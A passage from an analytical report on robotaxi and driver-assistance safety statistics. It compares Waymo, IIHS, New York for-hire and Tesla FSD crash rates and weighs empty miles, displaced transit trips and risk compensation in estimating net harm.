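The researchers made their judgements independently of Waymo, but they relied on Waymo's crash descriptions and mileage data. The rate covers only Waymo, so it cannot support claims about robotaxis in general. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that were at least possibly reportable, but the researchers had no mileage data from which to calculate a rate. Reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS quoted its president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow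 continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### Two human injury rates for San Francisco

Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's table but 1.27 in the IIHS table. Part of this fivefold difference comes from under-reporting, which Waymo corrects for and IIHS does not. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 makes roughly the same correction. Both tables count crashed vehicles and exclude freeways, so those choices don't explain the difference.

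| City | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate corrected for under-reporting | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | about 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | about 2.5 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | about 2.1 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | about 1.9 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction removes almost all of the gap. In San Francisco, the two rates still differ by a factor of about 3.6. This seems to be mainly because the IIHS rate covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself during the study period. Waymo's benchmark starts from local counties, then gives extra weight to their busiest parts. If that reweighting raised San Francisco's rate by 29%, as it once did for the overall benchmark, a factor of about 2.8 would remain. Most of that would have to come from the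 difference between the city and the wider area, though the two sources also cover different years.

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS figures give a 76% reduction, with 0.31 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers. The two sources differ more on the number of crashes avoided. Each million miles of robotaxi driving avoids about 6 injury crashes by Waymo's figures and about 1 by those of IIHS.

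That second comparison is the important one for estimating net system harm. If Waymo's San Francisco benchmark were 1.9, the corrected IIHS rate, and everything else in its table stayed the same, the expected number of injury crashes across all five areas would fall from 1,023 to about 625. The reduction would still be about 71%, but the number of crashes avoided would drop from 841 to about 440. The serious-injury result would change less. Even if San Francisco's benchmark for those crashes were also too high by a factor of 3.6, human drivers would be expected to have about 34, compared with Waymo's 3.

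Waymo's benchmark better matches the driving its cars replace. A robotaxi ride across central San Francisco replaces other driving there, so suburban streets across the bay have little bearing on the comparison. Teoh and colleagues defended the wider area on practical grounds: people drive throughout it, its boundaries are well defined, and a county figure would have required assumptions about how to combine several mileage tables.

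But a more local benchmark depends on more detailed mileage estimates. If officials underestimate how far people drive in the busiest few square miles, the human crash rate there will look too high, and reweighting will multiply the error. The broader figures are uncertain too, since official mileage for the San Francisco area rose by 28% between 2023 and 2024, which IIHS's researchers thought might reflect a data error or a change in reporting. It seems reasonable to treat 841 as a plausible estimate of the crashes avoided and about 440 as a cautious one. Both estimates assume that every robotaxi mile replaced a human one.

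### Empty cars and types of crash

In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, the Waymo was empty. Robotaxis drive empty between passengers and on the way to charge. A human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt, so an empty car will tend to have fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better. Consistent with this, 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymos damaged only property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones.

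In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated how much empty cars lower the share of crashes that injure someone, across all companies that file federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS). Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. Among occupied robotaxis the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's crashes had injured people at the occupied rate, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would rise to a little over 1, still about 72% below its human benchmark.

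This adjustment makes sense when comparing driving skill, since the absence of a driver is not a form of skill. An estimate of total harm should leave it out, because a person who isn't in the car avoids the injury. Even then, the empty miles are only a benefit if they don't add much traffic.

The mix of crash types is also informative and can be studied without mileage data. Jang compared the share of robotaxi crashes of each type with the share in a national sample of police-reported human crashes, so the comparison could include companies that keep their mileage private. These shares don't show how often a fleet crashes, so a company could have a reassuring mix of crash types but a very high crash rate.

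Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share involving one vehicle turning across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars. The share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. Driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

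Waymo's figures, which do account for mileage, show the same pattern. Human drivers would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while Waymo's cars were in 15. That difference accounts for nearly half of the 841 crashes avoided. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, which went from an expected 169 to 88 and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light but has less control over whether the driver behind it is paying attention.

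The evidence doesn't suggest that robotaxis are rear-ended more often than human drivers, although some people worry that they brake too abruptly. IIHS's researchers found that Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was 40% below the human rate, but with only 13 such crashes, the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. These figures only cover collisions with the Waymo itself, so they provide little evidence about crashes among cars further back.

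Jang also found problems in the federal data that could mislead anyone counting incidents. Only the robotaxi was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159, even though the robotaxi was usually stationary when it was hit. This is probably because companies recover a robotaxi whenever it cannot continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up about ten times as large a share for robotaxis as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

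The wording of the reports is biased in the companies' favour. Jang used a language model to identify from the companies' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other, and compared its answers with separate fields recording where the vehicles had made contact. In 26 crashes those fields showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answers matched in only 7. Jang therefore relied on the contact fields for the rear-end result. The IIHS researchers used the descriptions to decide which car had struck the other. Their finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, which is based on two crashes, therefore deserves more caution than their overall rate.

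### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths matter most but are the hardest harm to measure because they are rare. In the areas and years that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The federal reports contained no fatal crashes for driverless cars. But human drivers would average only 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and by chance would have none about a third of the time.

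The rule of three gives an upper limit on a death rate when no deaths have been recorded. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if no deaths occur in n miles, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 50 million miles, the limit is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, so the record up to the end of 2024 was compatible with a death rate almost three times the human rate of 2.2. It was also compatible with a rate near zero. Showing that a fleet's rate is below 2.2 would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

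Waymo has now driven twice that far. At the IIHS human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes with serious injuries or worse, unless a police report was still missing, so the number is probably between zero and three. If it is zero, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, half the human rate. With one fatal crash, the bound rises to about 1.7, still below the human rate. With two, it is about 2.3, and the data could not rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as human drivers.

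The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes a lower death rate likely, because serious-injury and fatal crashes share many causes, such as speed and running red lights. But this inference depends on robotaxis' serious crashes being fatal about as often as human drivers' serious crashes. That might not be true of a system with an unusual fault, like the one that made Cruise's car drag a pedestrian.

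Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put their software in the place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes such as speeding. However, the simulation cannot include deaths that only a robotaxi would cause, because the researchers drew every case from crashes involving human drivers.

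The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting them would make the results less precise, and it notes that recent driving makes up most of the total. A new fault can still go unnoticed in the average. If an update has driven 10 million miles without a death, its death rate could still, by the rule of three, be up to 30 per 100 million miles, nearly fourteen times the human rate. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a dangerous update could be on the road for weeks before anyone could detect the danger from the death rate.

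## Robotaxis in New York: the driving they would replace and add

Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, but a robotaxi in New York would compete first with people who drive taxis, Ubers and Lyfts for a living. If those drivers crash less than other people, every mile a robotaxi takes from them displaces less harm. In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, tested this with the advocacy group Open Plans in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*

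Schwartz's team calculated that Waymo's cars had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles, but 1.5 times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Newspapers widely repeated the second figure. The researchers then retracted their safety analysis, citing "data discrepancies" in the city's records of serious crashes, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) quotes their revised analysis, in which Waymo's rate is 62% lower for injury crashes and 87% lower for deaths and serious injuries.

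All of Waymo's figures come from other cities. Waymo only tested eight cars in New York, each with a specialist at the wheel, before its permit expired in March 2026. Vital City, a New York policy journal, calls the pilot a success because no one reported a collision. But even if each car had driven 147 miles a day for seven months, New York's for-hire drivers would have averaged only about 0.5 injury crashes over the same total distance.

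### How the serious-crash comparison failed

A critical article in City Journal gives the original counts. Waymo had three crashes with a death or serious injury in 220 million miles (0.014 per million miles), while the for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in 2025 (0.009 per million miles). However, a fleet as safe as the for-hire drivers would average two such crashes in 220 million miles and would have three or more about a third of the time. The researchers had published overlapping 95% intervals, 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet, and acknowledged that the two rates might be comparable.

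The 16 crashes were also counted under a narrower definition of injury. They came from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses for-hire drivers and whose category covers only injuries that immediately threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment. For all vehicles in New York, the researchers applied a broader formula, which included concussions and fractures, to police records. That gave 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury, 252 of them fatal, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The for-hire fleet had 16 such crashes and 15 fatal ones, which, taken literally, would mean that its drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without also killing someone.

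This mismatch also undermines the claim in Open Plans' announcement, *NEW STUDY*, that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than the city's average driver. In the same report, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New Yorkers, and yellow cab drivers had even more. For-hire drivers were roughly level with everyone else on fatal crashes. It seems implausible that they are about average for mild and fatal crashes, yet 14 times safer for those in between. Stricter reporting rules may make professional drivers look a little worse than they are, but can't explain a gap that large.

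City Journal estimated that for-hire vehicles would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16 if their ratio of serious to fatal crashes had matched the whole city's. That makes Waymo's rate 87% lower, the same figure as in the revised report. Even this may overstate Waymo's advantage somewhat, because its threshold for a serious injury seems to be stricter than New York's. At City Journal's rate, for-hire drivers would have about 24 serious crashes in 220 million miles. Waymo had three, so few that, allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from 63% to 97%.

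For deaths alone, the comparison shows no advantage for Waymo. City Journal counts two of Waymo's three serious crashes as fatal, and at the for-hire fleet's rate, 220 million miles would bring 1.9 fatal crashes. The comparison is demanding because New York's for-hire vehicles have about 0.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, well under half the rate IIHS found for drivers in Waymo's cities. Two fatal crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than the for-hire fleet.

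### The Waymo at the red light

The argument centred on one of those two fatal crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting in a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A human driving a Tesla hit the line at 98 mph and killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. City Journal describes the sequence of impacts differently, but also says the Waymo was stationary. In the other fatal crash, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a different vehicle then struck the rider.

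Miller points out that the San Francisco crash was one of the three serious crashes counted against Waymo. Without it, Waymo would have had two in 220 million miles, almost exactly the for-hire rate as the researchers first calculated it. Waymo's rate came out at "1.5 times" the for-hire rate only because of this collision, which the robotaxi did nothing to cause.

That is a good reason to distrust the number, but the crash should still be counted. If a yellow cab had been waiting at that light, the crash would have counted against the for-hire fleet, and some of that fleet's 16 crashes may well have been similar. Removing blameless crashes from Waymo's record alone would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. Vital City also notes that no one has ever found Waymo at fault in a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. This claim has the same weakness, because Vital City gives no equivalent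 count for New York's drivers. It sensibly recommends recording fault for every crash and comparing robotaxis with the professional fleet under standard definitions of severity.

The finding on injury crashes is much more reliable, because Waymo's original rate of 0.71 per million miles is based on about 156 crashes and New York has over 40,000 injury crashes a year. Schwartz's team was also right that the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Each million robotaxi miles avoids about three injury crashes when compared with Waymo's own benchmark of 3.77, but about 1.4 when compared with the 2.15 that the researchers first reported for New York's for-hire vehicles. Some of that difference is probably due to reporting, since Waymo raises its benchmark to account for crashes not reported to police.

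Few places have the records to make such a comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used 2020 mileage and crash data from Uber's San Francisco drivers as its human baseline. Uber had given the state regulator 99.99% of the required data that year. Lyft had given 30%, so the study left it out. A year later, both companies redacted so much that neither passed 30%. Open Plans now wants robotaxi companies to compare themselves with for-hire drivers before they can get a licence. That would work only if the ride-hailing companies also had to supply usable data.

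Schwartz told Nessen he expects robotaxis to eventually become clearly safer than professional drivers. He had taken about a dozen Waymo rides and never saw the car exceed the speed limit, but he doubted this would continue with ten companies competing for passengers. Waymo's record can't show whether such competition would lead robotaxis to speed, because it covers only one company's cars.

### Miles with nobody aboard

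Crash rates per mile also don't account for how many miles a robotaxi drives to provide the same rides. Schwartz's team calculated that Waymo's cars in California drove 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger aboard, while New York's Ubers and Lyfts drove 1.49. If robotaxis replaced those rides one for one, total driving for them would rise by 15%. Empty miles would rise by 45%, from 0.49 to 0.71 per passenger mile, though Vital City mistakenly reports the increase in empty miles as almost 15%.

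Awad Abdelhalim, a transport researcher at MIT, found even more empty driving in the reports Waymo files with California's utilities regulator. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) covers August 2023 to December 2025, when Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles. Its cars had no passenger for 46% of that distance, so they drove 1.85 miles for every mile with a passenger. Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* reports that the average empty time between passengers fell from 28 minutes to 18. But the driving that cars do while waiting for a booking has not declined.

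Abdelhalim's explanation is that robotaxis start from depots and have to spread out across the city, while human drivers start from wherever they live. Batteries add to this. According to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to manage robotaxi fleets, Waymo has served San Francisco mainly from one depot in the south-east of its area, and its electric Jaguars have a range of about 250 miles. (A human driver's trip in from home would be missing from any count that begins when the driver logs in, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.)

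Robotaxis could drive more or fewer empty miles in New York than in California. City Journal argues that empty driving depends mainly on how close together passengers are, so a robotaxi in Manhattan would find its next fare sooner. It also notes that New York's yellow cabs drive 2.43 miles per occupied mile, so replacing them with robotaxis at California's rate would cut their mileage by about 30%. But Schwartz's team estimated that Waymo's cars in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked, which would be difficult in New York. In the team's model, each percentage point of lost parking time adds 1.5% to the empty miles, so cars that parked for only 33% of their waiting time would drive about 1.97 miles per occupied mile, nearly a third more than an Uber or Lyft. Waymo agreed that parking matters and told Streetsblog NYC (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans, that its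 empty driving was falling.

The researchers also considered 2,000 robotaxis arriving in the city. If the robotaxis replaced no other taxi trips, they would add 293,800 miles of driving a day, or 147 miles each. If they replaced Uber and Lyft rides at the ratios above, they would add about 38,000 miles a day.

### How much extra driving would cancel the safety gain

David Zipper, who writes about transport for Bloomberg, told Streetsblog SF that these empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of robotaxi companies.

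Suppose people drive M miles with h crashes per mile, and robotaxis replace all of that driving. The robotaxis have a crash rate lower by a fraction r but drive a fraction g more miles. Total crashes then change from hM to (1 − r)(1 + g)hM, which is an increase only if g is greater than r/(1 − r).

| Reduction in crashes per mile | Growth in driving that would cancel it | Reduction left after 15% more driving |
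|---|---|---|
| 62% (revised New York report, injury crashes) | 163% | 56% |
| 68% (IIHS, crashes people would report) | 213% | 63% |
| 82% (Waymo, injury crashes) | 456% | 79% |

Empty miles therefore reduce the benefit but don't come close to reversing it, as long as the robotaxis replace other cars. Even with the scarce parking assumed in the researchers' model, the benefit would shrink only from 62% to about 50%.

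People may also travel more if they don't have to drive. Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington combined 26 earlier studies and found an average predicted rise in driving of about 6% if American cities made a major shift to autonomous vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study*. The predicted rise was still over 5% if people shared autonomous taxis instead of owning the cars. The same researchers warned that empty vehicles could as much as double the miles driven in a city. A 6% rise in driving would reduce IIHS's 68% drop to 66%, and a doubling would reduce it to 36%.

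But the formula measures growth relative to the driving that robotaxis replace, which may be a small part of a city's total. If robotaxis replaced 2% of a city's driving and caused its total driving to grow by 6%, g would be 300% and, at IIHS's rate, crashes would rise. The Texas forecast assumes widespread adoption, so it doesn't describe that case.

The formula also sets C, the change in everyone else's crashes, to zero. Suppose the 2,000 robotaxis replaced Ubers and Lyfts. They would have about 76 injury crashes a year at Waymo's rate of 0.71 per million miles. The revised 62% reduction implies a for-hire rate of about 1.87, so the human drivers would have had about 175 crashes, and the city would avoid roughly 100. That gain would be canceled if the extra traffic made the rest of New York's driving 0.25% more dangerous. The extra 38,000 miles a day is less than 1% of what the for-hire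 fleet already drives, so a large effect seems unlikely, but the city's crash statistics would be too noisy to show a small one.

### Passengers who would have taken the train

Zipper also argues in Streetsblog NYC that trips lost from public transport can offset the benefit of safer miles. This argument is harder to answer than the first. When someone leaves the subway for a robotaxi, no car disappears from the road and the train still runs, so the robotaxi's crashes are almost entirely additional, however well it drives.

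The calculation also needs k, the share of robotaxi passenger miles that would otherwise have been traveled in an Uber or Lyft. Every 100 miles with a passenger aboard takes 171 miles of robotaxi driving and removes 149 × k miles of human driving. With 62% fewer injury crashes per mile, total injury crashes stay the same when 171 × 0.38 = 149 × k, so k is about 0.44. Injury crashes would rise if less than 44% of passenger miles replaced Uber or Lyft travel and the rest came from the subway or were new. For passengers who would have driven themselves, and so without empty miles between riders, the threshold is 55% at IIHS's crash reduction and 31% at Waymo's.

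The effect on deaths depends on how dangerous the replaced trips were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that travelling a given distance would cause 200 deaths by car and 10 by public transport. Robotaxis would cause 20 deaths over that distance if they were 90% safer than human drivers, and 100 if they were 50% safer. Waymo's record on deaths is still too short to rule out the 50% figure.

| What passengers would otherwise have used | Deaths before | Change if robotaxis are 90% safer | Change if they are 50% safer |
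|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 200 | −180 | −100 |
| Half cars, half transit | 105 | −85 | −5 |
| One tenth cars, nine tenths transit | 29 | −9 | +71 |
| All transit | 10 | +10 | +90 |

With these numbers, a robotaxi that is 90% safer could draw most of its passengers from trains and still save lives, because the car trips it replaces are so dangerous. One that is 50% safer would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 53% of its passengers came from trains. Empty miles would worsen the results in both columns. Real death rates per passenger mile usually count only the people on board, so they miss pedestrians hit by vehicles. This also makes walking and cycling hard to compare with driving, because a mile on foot may be riskier for the traveller than a mile in a car but endangers hardly anyone else.

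The nearest evidence on what robotaxi passengers would otherwise do comes from Uber and Lyft. *Emissions from NYC For Hire Vehicle FHV Industry* found that the mileage of the city's for-hire fleet grew by 129% between 2010 and 2018. It cites the transport consultant Bruce Schaller, who concluded that for-hire trips mainly displaced transit, walking and cycling. Streetsblog USA (2021) covered an older study, which found that ride-hail trips involved more than twice as much driving as passengers would otherwise have done.

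If robotaxis attracted passengers in the same way, fewer than half of their trips would replace car trips, which is close to the thresholds for injury crashes. That would make Zipper's objection decisive or nearly so. But when Uber and Lyft entered the city, it had far fewer ride-hail passengers for them to attract. New York's for-hire vehicles now make about 856,000 trips a day, so a robotaxi charging similar fares would probably take many of its customers from them. Much lower fares would be more likely to draw people off the subway. Waymo's north-east policy manager, Anthony Perez, told Streetsblog NYC that the company wants to replace trips in personal cars, but a survey of how passengers would otherwise have travelled would be better evidence than the company's intentions.

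City rules could also affect whether robotaxis replace driving or add to it. Vital City proposes requiring every robotaxi to have one of New York's existing taxi medallions, the limited number of permits that yellow cabs carry. A robotaxi that took over a working cab's medallion would replace a vehicle that drives more miles without passengers than Waymo's cars do, while one that used an idle medallion would add a car to the streets.

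Vital City also suggests sending the first robotaxis to neighbourhoods far from the subway, where they would be less likely to take passengers from trains. But many households there don't own cars, including about 60% of those in the Bronx, so there would be less private driving to replace. Some of the rides would be trips that people couldn't make before. These would increase net system harm by adding exposure, and the measure doesn't count the benefit of visiting a doctor or a relative.

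## Driver assistance and how drivers respond to it

Unlike robotaxis, most cars with automated features still have a human driver, and whether these features prevent crashes depends partly on how that driver responds. Some drivers may take more risks, such as driving faster, because they feel safer. This response, called risk compensation, cancels part or all of a safety gain.

The offset is the share of the engineering gain that behaviour cancels:

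offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if nobody drove differently)

Suppose crashes in a country kill 800 car occupants and 200 pedestrians a year. Seat belts would prevent a quarter of the occupant deaths, or 200, if nobody drove differently. But suppose belted drivers take more risks and have 10% more crashes of every kind. Occupant deaths then fall to 660 instead of 600, and pedestrian deaths rise to 220. Belts save 120 lives instead of 200, so the riskier driving offsets 40% of their benefit. If crashes rose by 25%, total deaths would return to 1,000 and the offset would be 100%.

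Pedestrian deaths help researchers detect risk compensation, because a seat belt doesn't protect people outside the car. If, say, 20 more pedestrians die when more drivers buckle up, riskier driving is a likely reason, but nobody would record those deaths as seat-belt incidents.

### Seat belts and anti-lock brakes

In the 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that these rules had not reduced deaths, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that a research assistant compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the regulation, and found no benefit. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people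 outside cars had offset all the lives saved inside them.

Other researchers soon disputed that conclusion, which relied on a counterfactual baseline built from past trends in deaths and economic conditions. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited studies in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found an offset much smaller than the engineering gain. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset.

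An experiment with taxi drivers in Munich avoided the need for such a baseline. Researchers randomly assigned the drivers cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can still steer while braking hard. An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting these brakes to every car in Germany would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl set out the opposing hypothesis that less cautious driving would cancel the benefit. The two groups had similar overall crash rates but different types of crash.

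This result is consistent with a full offset but doesn't prove one. Anti-lock brakes might prevent some crashes and cause others even if nobody drives less carefully. For example, a driver who can still steer during an emergency stop can also swerve off the road. Similarly, in the United States, NHTSA reported that an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Faster driving was only one of the suggested explanations.

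Later evidence on seat belts suggests a much smaller offset than Peltzman's. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, used annual data on belt use and deaths from every American state between 1983 and 1997, when nearly all of them passed belt laws. Allowing for the possibility that danger on the roads affects how many people buckle up, they found that the laws were associated with 4% to 6% fewer occupant deaths, and found no significant support for risk compensation. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data and estimated that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths by 5% to 9%.

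However, Cohen and Einav also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated. The formula above would count this shortfall as an offset, whether it came from riskier driving or from an overestimate of the engineering gain. Cohen and Einav found no clear sign of riskier driving, so NHTSA's estimate of that gain may have been too high.

The question isn't fully settled. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, though these tests used aggregate data. A full offset now looks like the exception, at least for seat belts.

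### Emergency braking and partial automation

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent. Together with a forward collision warning, it halves rear-end crashes, according to *Advanced driver assistance*, a summary by IIHS and HLDI, its sister institute for insurance data. The warning alone reduces them by 27%. Systems that recognise pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%. These figures come from real roads, so they already include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took. Drivers rarely feel the system act, so they have little to adapt to, and they still have to do all the ordinary driving themselves.

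Partial automation does much of the ordinary driving while a human supervises. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and the institute's president compared it to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that BMWs and Minis with emergency braking had 13% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control, and almost the same when lane centring was added. Adaptive cruise control may improve drivers' behaviour, since CleanTechnica (2024) links it to longer following distances and fewer lane changes.

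Insurance claims could fail to show a benefit from partial automation, because many claims come from low-speed bumps and the technology is mainly for fast roads. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, according to Automotive Fleet. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes and looked at freeways separately from other roads.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino found that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than those without, and Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. Crash rates were lower still in cars with partial automation. But she did not consider this convincing evidence that the automation was preventing crashes, because she could not tell whether drivers had it switched on, and people who buy better-equipped cars may drive differently.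 The cars were also between five and eleven years old, and *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes* notes that newer systems may work better.

### Taking risks and failing to watch

Partial automation can also lead to complacency, a failure to monitor a system because it usually works. Unlike a driver who chooses more risk by setting the car to go faster, a complacent driver who doesn't notice the car running a red light may believe they are being careful.

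Complacency can cancel a large improvement in software. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver fails to correct one in 10,000 of them, which results in one crash per million miles. An update reduces errors to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now has less to do, misses one in 1,000. The crash rate is unchanged, so the offset is 100%, even though nobody chose to take a risk. If the driver missed one error in 5,000 instead, there would be one crash every five million miles.

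Attention seems to decline as drivers get used to driver assistance. In 2020, researchers from IIHS and MIT reported on 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for a month. Those using a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Only ten people drove the Volvo, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

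Tesla has published more favourable evidence about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can handle most driving on city streets and highways but requires constant supervision. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, highway drivers using FSD had a third as many fatigue events per mile as people driving Teslas themselves. Warnings about inattention came shortly before only 2.5% of automated lane changes, though that was about 13 million lane changes in two months. A camera that tracks where drivers are looking also can't detect whether they are thinking about the road.

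Preventing complacency and discouraging risk-taking require different measures. Better monitoring might catch a driver who looks away, but it wouldn't stop someone from choosing Tesla's more aggressive "Mad Max" mode. Former employees said FSD regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced that mode, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, which summarises a Reuters investigation.

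In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman mentions anecdotal evidence that drunk people are relying on FSD to get home. The effect of this on net harm depends on what they would have done otherwise. FSD might make the trip safer for someone who would have driven drunk anyway, but it adds a dangerous trip for someone who would have taken a taxi.

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla executives have claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. The data in Tesla's European dossier show how much such a claim depends on what FSD is compared with. Between January and October 2025, North American Teslas with the latest hardware had 382 major crashes in 1.91 billion miles on FSD, or 0.20 per million miles. Tesla counts a crash as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.

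| Human baseline | Major crashes per million miles | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla calculates it | about 1.5 | 87% |
| Old Teslas without active safety features | 1.18 | 83% |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 0.51 | 61% |
| The same Teslas, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 0.39 | 49% |

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla's estimate that the US average is one major crash per 660,000 miles. Tesla based that estimate on crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed away, and many of these don't set off an airbag. When a University of Michigan researcher used only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison for Reuters, the claimed tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

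Even the corrected comparison is biased in Tesla's favour, because its cars were 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for the American fleet, and older cars often lack automatic emergency braking. In the table, the gap between FSD and old Teslas shrinks by about two thirds when FSD is compared instead with Teslas that have active safety features.

Road type accounts for some of the remaining gap. Highways have fewer crashes per mile, and FSD drove 63% of its miles on them, compared with 46% for manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. If those manually driven cars had covered the same mix of roads as FSD, they would have had about 752 major crashes, compared with FSD's 382.

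That is the fairest comparison in the table, but it doesn't measure displaced harm. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that its figures are associations rather than causal estimates. Drivers can turn FSD off in a storm or at an awkward junction, so the harder miles count as manual driving. The 49% reduction would disappear if FSD's miles were about half as dangerous as other miles on the same class of road. Waymo's researchers found that time and place alone could change a human benchmark by a factor of up to 1.71. A bias of that size in FSD's favour would shrink the reduction to 13%.

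Koopman concluded that an earlier Tesla report left open whether a fair comparison would show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. The dossier addresses part of that criticism by separating road types. This makes it more likely that FSD has some benefit, but the dossier still compares miles that drivers chose to hand over with miles they chose to drive themselves. The result also measures FSD with a driver supervising, so it is little guide to how safely FSD would drive alone.

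Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. On busy city roads, FSD's rate of major crashes fell by 43% from 2024 to 2025 while its mileage there grew more than fivefold. If drivers were becoming complacent, better software more than offset the effect on those roads. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance.

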